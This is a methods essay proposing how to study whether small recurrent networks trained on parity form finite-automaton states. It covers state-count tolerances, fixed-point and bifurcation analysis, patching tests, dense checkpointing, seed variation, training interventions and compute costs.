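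A study could start from the setup of van Rossem and Saxe, in which each run lasts 1,000 epochs (16,000 updates). It would train one version with ReLU units and one with tanh units, because only tanh units can saturate at 1 and −1.

### The measurements

The *state count* is the number of groups that remain after we join every pair of hidden vectors closer together than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If A joins B and B joins C, all three form one state. The tolerance should be the same absolute distance throughout the run, so that the count changes only when vectors move.

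Distances need no tolerance. The study would record the distance within each of the 2.1 million or so pairs of training strings, keeping equivalent pairs separate from inequivalent ones. Chung and colleagues use a convenient summary,

$$q = \frac{R}{\Delta},$$

where $R$ is the average distance from a hidden vector to the centre of its class and $\Delta$ is the distance between the centres. If $q$ is below 0.5, a vector at the average distance is still closer to its own centre than to the other one. Chung and colleagues followed $q$ along strings longer than those in training. It stayed below 0.5 in tanh networks but eventually rose above it in affine ones.

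However, $q$ assumes one cluster per class. A network that counts 1s modulo 4, with its states at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, would solve parity perfectly, but its even states would centre on 1, its odd states on 2, and $q$ would be 1. Redundant states were common in van Rossem and Saxe's networks, so the study would also need the individual distances.

The *consistency of transitions* is how often two histories in the same group also share a group after the same symbol is appended to both, computed over all such pairs. A second score, *closure*, is the share of ten-symbol histories whose extensions by one symbol land in a group that already exists. When both scores reach 1, the extracted automaton is deterministic and finite. A network with only one state also scores 1 on both, so neither score is very informative unless accuracy is measured too.

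A study could measure accuracy beyond the trained lengths with the thresholds from *The Automaton Underneath*. The paper counts a set of runs as generalising if median accuracy at position 512 is above 0.9, and as a shortcut if accuracy is above 0.9 at position 32, the trained length, but below 0.6 at position 512. Random test strings can miss errors, so the test set should also include strings made almost entirely of one symbol. For example, the spoiled parity network with $a = 0.9$ goes wrong on a 1 followed by seven 0s, but seven 0s in a row begin at only about one position in 128 of a random string.

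The study would record the norm of all the weights, and separately the norm of the recurrent matrix $U$, which determines how quickly old differences shrink. In the tanh network, it would also measure how far the network is from saturation, using the distance between a hidden vector and its saturated version after both are scaled to length 1. Merrill and Tsilivis define the saturated version as the hidden vector's limit when all the weights are multiplied by larger and larger numbers.

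With the input held at 0, a fixed point is a hidden vector $h^*$ with $f(h^*, 0) = h^*$. It is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives there has magnitude below 1, which means that small displacements die away. Under repeated 1s, a parity network should have a stable cycle of length two. The SCYFI algorithm of Eisenmann and colleagues can search for both fixed points and cycles in the ReLU network. They count a bifurcation wherever a fixed point or cycle appears, disappears or changes stability between neighbouring settings of the weights, and the same rule works for neighbouring checkpoints. In the tanh network, one can start from each saved hidden vector, feed in a thousand 0s and see where the hidden state settles. This misses unstable points but finds those that the network reaches from the training strings.

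Another check can prove that a network is correct on strings of every length. It requires finding separate regions of hidden space such that each symbol maps every region strictly inside the correct one. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) applies this check to tiny tanh networks that add binary numbers. In the one-unit tanh parity machine with $w = 1.5$, a 0 sends every value between 0.5 and 1 to a value between 0.64 and 0.91, and a 1 sends it to the mirror image of that range. The same holds with the signs reversed, so even and odd can never mix, however long the string is. Finding such regions in 100 dimensions would be much harder.

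### Counting states before and after training

The spoiled parity network produces eight different hidden values on the 15 shortest strings: 0, 0.09, 0.1, 0.19, 0.81, 0.9, 0.91 and 1. The number of states depends on the tolerance for counting nearby values as the same state.

| Tolerance | States |
|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 8 |
| 0.01 to 0.09 | 6 |
| 0.09 to 0.62 | 2 |
| above 0.62 | 1 |

None of these counts is wrong, but the count stays at two over by far the widest range of tolerances. A study should plot the count against the tolerance at each checkpoint and look for such a plateau. The main curve can then use a single tolerance chosen in advance.

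Kolen gives a more extreme example of how the choice of regions affects the result. An observer checks a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and records whether it is on the left or the right. Across wheels of different speeds, the records form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, though a machine with a stack can. If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions instead of two, even a machine with a stack cannot recognise the resulting language.

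An untrained network can also look like an automaton. Suppose a network has one hidden number that starts at 0 and follows $h' = 0.1h + 0.9x$, where $x$ is the current symbol, 0 or 1. After any string, the latest symbol contributes 0.9 or 0, the one before it 0.09 or 0, and so on. With a tolerance of 0.5, the network has two states. With 0.05 it has four, and with 0.005 it has eight. Parity also requires two states, and the transitions between this network's two states are consistent, but those states record only the latest symbol. An analyst who looked only at the count would think the network had the parity machine before training began.

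Small weights produce this effect in general. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková study networks in which each update multiplies distances between hidden vectors by at most $C < 1$. If two histories end in the same $n$ symbols, their hidden vectors are at most $C^n\sqrt{N}$ apart, where $N$ is the number of hidden units and each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Histories with the same recent symbols therefore cluster together without any training. In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, Hammer and Tiňo (2003) proved that such networks can be approximated by machines that remember only a fixed number of recent symbols. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková recommend always comparing a trained network with models extracted before training.

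Transformers have this problem too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which tokens the feature was active on. In many settings, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones, especially in the larger models. The two did differ in one measure, the variety of tokens that a feature responded to. This variety increased in the later layers of trained networks, while features in random networks mostly kept responding to one token or a few.

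Heap and colleagues compared the trained model with several kinds of random network. One was the model as it was before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and these resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did. The parity study needs both the untrained network, to show what structure existed before training, and a randomised copy of each checkpoint, to show how much of its apparent structure comes from the size of its weights alone.

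### Information that the network does not use

Suppose a network's hidden vector has two entries, the parity so far and the first symbol of the string, and the output depends only on the parity. A probe can read the first symbol perfectly, although changing that entry would never affect the output. A linear probe can also fit any labels on 15 strings if their hidden vectors in a 100-unit network are linearly independent, so the study should test every probe on strings it wasn't trained on and on the untrained networks.

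Patching tests whether the network uses the information, but replacing the whole hidden vector of a recurrent network can't show whether it has automaton-like states. The network's later behavior depends only on that vector and the inputs that follow, so after we swap in the vector from another history, the network will continue exactly as it would have after that history, with or without such states.

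A better test replaces each hidden vector with the average vector for its supposed state and then feeds the network long continuations. If the answers stay correct, the differences between vectors in the same state don't matter. A second test changes only the component that separates the even state from the odd state. If that component carries the state, the later answers should flip, while a random change of the same size should do much less. The study would repeat both tests at each checkpoint. If a probe can decode parity at epoch 50 but changing the component has no effect until epoch 200, the information was present well before the network used it as a state.

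### Checkpoint spacing

Suppose the distance between two hidden vectors halves every 50 updates. Checkpoints 500 updates apart would show the distance dropping from 1 to 0.001, which looks like a sudden merger. Checkpoints 10 updates apart would show it falling smoothly, by about 13% each time.

Published checkpoints are often far too sparse for studying how structure forms. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) studies how well recent weight changes predict the next few, using one checkpoint per epoch for image classifiers and one per 1,000 steps for Pythia. That spacing is reasonable for trends over long stretches of training, but it can't show how a change that takes 100 steps unfolds.

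A parity network has about 10,600 weights, which take up 42 kilobytes, so the study can save them all after every update. A full run of 16,000 updates would then need about 0.7 gigabytes. The study needn't save the hidden vectors, since it can recompute them from the weights.

Dense checkpoints also help tell the accounts apart. A gradual merger looks smoother as the checkpoints get closer together, but the number of stable fixed points is a whole number, so it must jump when it changes. If it jumps between two consecutive updates, the researcher can interpolate linearly between the two sets of weights to find where the bifurcation occurs. The network's accuracy on strings of a given length may still change smoothly across that point.

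### Variation between runs

A single run might be unusual, so the study needs many seeds. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compare whole runs in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. They trained 40 networks with different seeds on each task and computed 14 summaries of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their norm and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model in which each hidden state represents a stage of training, not a state of an automaton that the network implements.

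Training runs on addition modulo 113 took several routes through the stages. Some passed through what Hu and colleagues call "detour" stages, which other runs skip and which are associated with slower learning. On the fastest route, the weight norm dropped by 1.68 standard deviations after the first stage, while slower routes began with a drop of 0.59 or 2.08. The time spent in each stage accounted for nearly all the variation in when runs converged ($R^2 = 0.977$), but this calculation used the complete runs, so it was not a forecast.

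The detours came from the training set-up, not the task. When Hu and colleagues restored layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, and used smaller batches, the network learned about 30 times faster and training followed the same route with every random seed.

For the parity task, one could fit a hidden Markov model to the measurements above instead of to general summaries of the weights. The fit would show whether networks from every seed grow a tree before merging, or whether some go directly to a small automaton. But a hidden Markov model divides even a smooth run into stages. Hu and colleagues describe the training of a standard image classifier as smooth and insensitive to the seed, yet their method still produced a chain of stages for it. One therefore needs the raw curves to decide whether a boundary between stages is real.

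### Interventions on training

Suppose that in all 40 runs the weights grow first, then equivalent histories merge, and then errors on long strings disappear. This order could rule out some causes but could not establish one, no matter how often checkpoints were saved. For example, if equivalent histories have all merged while most tanh units are still far from 1 and −1, saturation did not cause the merging.

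To go further, the study has to change the training and measure what else changes. Van Rossem and Saxe have already varied the initial scale and the amount of data, and a new study could repeat their grid with all the measurements. It could also test their merger condition more directly. That condition depends on the number of continuations two histories share, not on the total number of strings. The study could compare training on all 1,023 strings of up to nine symbols with training on a random half of the original 2,047. The two sets are almost the same size, but two histories of length two share 255 continuations in the first and only about 128 in the second, because a continuation counts only if the set contains it after both histories. The second set also includes strings of ten symbols, so the comparison wouldn't completely isolate the effect of shared continuations.

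Rescaling the weights after every training update holds their norm fixed. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by other researchers that largely removed delayed generalisation by confining the weights to a ball of fixed size. On parity, the rescaling should begin only once the network fits its training strings. By a rough calculation, the recurrent matrix in van Rossem and Saxe's set-up starts with a norm of about 1. If it stayed there, no hidden-state update could increase the distance between two hidden vectors, and the network could not form two stable fixed points under repeated 0s. Holding the norm from the start would therefore prevent learning for a reason unrelated to saturation.

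The order of the data needs its own random seed, separate from the one for the initial weights, because data order alone sometimes changed the mechanism that models learned in the permutation experiments of Li and colleagues. Forty runs could combine eight sets of initial weights with five data orders, which would show how much of the variation comes from each.

The most useful intervention is probably to branch several runs from one checkpoint, saved just after the network has grown its full tree of states. One copy would continue training unchanged, another would train with a fixed weight norm, and others would get new data orders. Since the copies share the same past, later differences must come from what happened after the split. Branching at several points would also show when the outcome becomes hard to change.

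Matching separate runs by their loss is a poor substitute for branching a single run. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) compared thirteen training histories of small GPT-style models and found that runs with similar loss, accuracy or training step could later develop differently. A branch must copy everything that affects the next update. Van Rossem and Saxe used plain gradient descent without momentum, so a branch of their run must copy the weights and the position in the data order. Optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, which the branch must copy too.

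A branch could also block mergers by adding a penalty whenever two equivalent histories come closer than a distance $\delta$:

$$\max(0,\ \delta - \|h_1 - h_2\|)^2.$$

The network might satisfy this by keeping the histories separate along a direction that doesn't affect its outputs, while merging them along every direction that does. It would then still generalise, even though the state count stayed high. The experiment needs the patching tests because they would reveal this.

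Blocking bifurcations is harder. The generalised teacher forcing of Eisenmann and colleagues supplies part of the hidden vector, so on parity it would nearly give the network its states. It would be better to start some networks with two stable states and see whether the sudden improvement on long strings disappears.

### What the accounts predict

In the table, P marks a prediction or finding from the papers, and I marks an untested inference from the account. Most entries for merging come from van Rossem and Saxe, those for saturation from Merrill and Tsilivis, and those for bifurcation from Eisenmann and colleagues.

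| Measurement or intervention | Merging | Saturation | Bifurcation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State count | Rises, then falls once the training loss is near zero (P) | Falls as the weights keep growing (P) | Stable destinations increase (P); the count of sampled states may still fall (I) |
| Pairs that come together | Pairs with the same outputs on all shared continuations, if the histories are long enough (P) | Pairs whose units have the same signs (I) | Pairs in the same basin of attraction (I) |
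| Accuracy on long strings | Jumps at all lengths together (P) | Improves gradually, if at all (I) | Improves first on shorter strings if the weights approach the critical point slowly (I) |
| Gradient at the jump | No spike needed (I) | Shrinks as units flatten (I) | Explodes or vanishes at certain bifurcations in ReLU networks (P) |
| Replacing vectors with their state's average | Safe once the vectors have merged (I) | Safe once the units have saturated (I) | Safe within a basin, even before the vectors meet (I) |
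| Larger initial weights | Fewer mergers (P) | Earlier finite-state behaviour (I) | Extra fixed points may exist from the start (I) |
| More training strings | More mergers (P) | No direct effect (I) | No direct effect (I) |
| Weight norm fixed after fitting | Mergers continue (I) | Simplification slows or stops (I) | Still possible, since the weights can change direction (I) |
| New data order | Little effect on which pairs merge (I) | Little effect if the norm grows as before (I) | May change when a state appears, or which appears first (I) |
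| Branches started just before the jump | Similar timing in each (I) | Timing follows the weight norm (I) | Timing may vary widely near the critical point (I) |

Varying the initial scale and fixing the norm give the clearest contrasts. Larger starting weights should hinder merging but help saturation. If states still merge in a tanh network whose norm is fixed, norm growth can't be causing the mergers, although the units might still saturate if the weights rearrange.

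The accounts could all be partly right. A bifurcation might create the two destinations, gradient descent might merge histories within each, and saturation might tighten the clusters afterwards. In that case, different interventions should affect different measurements. For example, holding the norm fixed would leave the clusters looser but would not change the number of destinations.

### Transformers and cost

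Several of these measurements need replacements in a transformer. A single pass has no fixed points to track, and the state count depends on the chosen layer, position and tolerance. Patching the latest position is no longer trivial, but it isn't enough. To test whether 100 and 010 are interchangeable, an experimenter would have to swap the stored keys and values for all three positions or block attention to those positions. Saturation would instead mean that a head puts nearly all its weight on one position as attention scores grow.

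The study should probably also switch its task to permutations of three objects, because transformers learn them in a single pass and the parity of the arrangement gives a coarser set of states to look for. The two mechanisms that Li and colleagues found would provide the predictions about attention heads and depth.

The recurrent study would need little compute. One training run takes roughly a trillion arithmetic operations, which a laptop can perform in minutes. Testing every combination of five initial scales, five amounts of data and two kinds of unit, with 40 seeds each, would take 2,000 runs. Saving a checkpoint after every update would take about 1.4 terabytes in total. Saving one per epoch would take only 85 gigabytes, and the researcher could rerun the interesting parts from their seeds.

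Testing the network on a hundred strings of 10,000 symbols at each of 1,000 checkpoints would take about 20 times as much computation as training it. The computation needed to search for fixed points is the hardest to predict because, as Eisenmann and colleagues found, it depends on the network's eigenvalues.

Training one 160-million-parameter transformer on permutations, as Li and colleagues did, takes more than a million times as much computation as one parity run, and the weights alone take up about 0.6 gigabytes per checkpoint. Most research groups could not train forty seeds in every condition, so it would make sense to run the parity study first and repeat only its most informative interventions on a smaller transformer.
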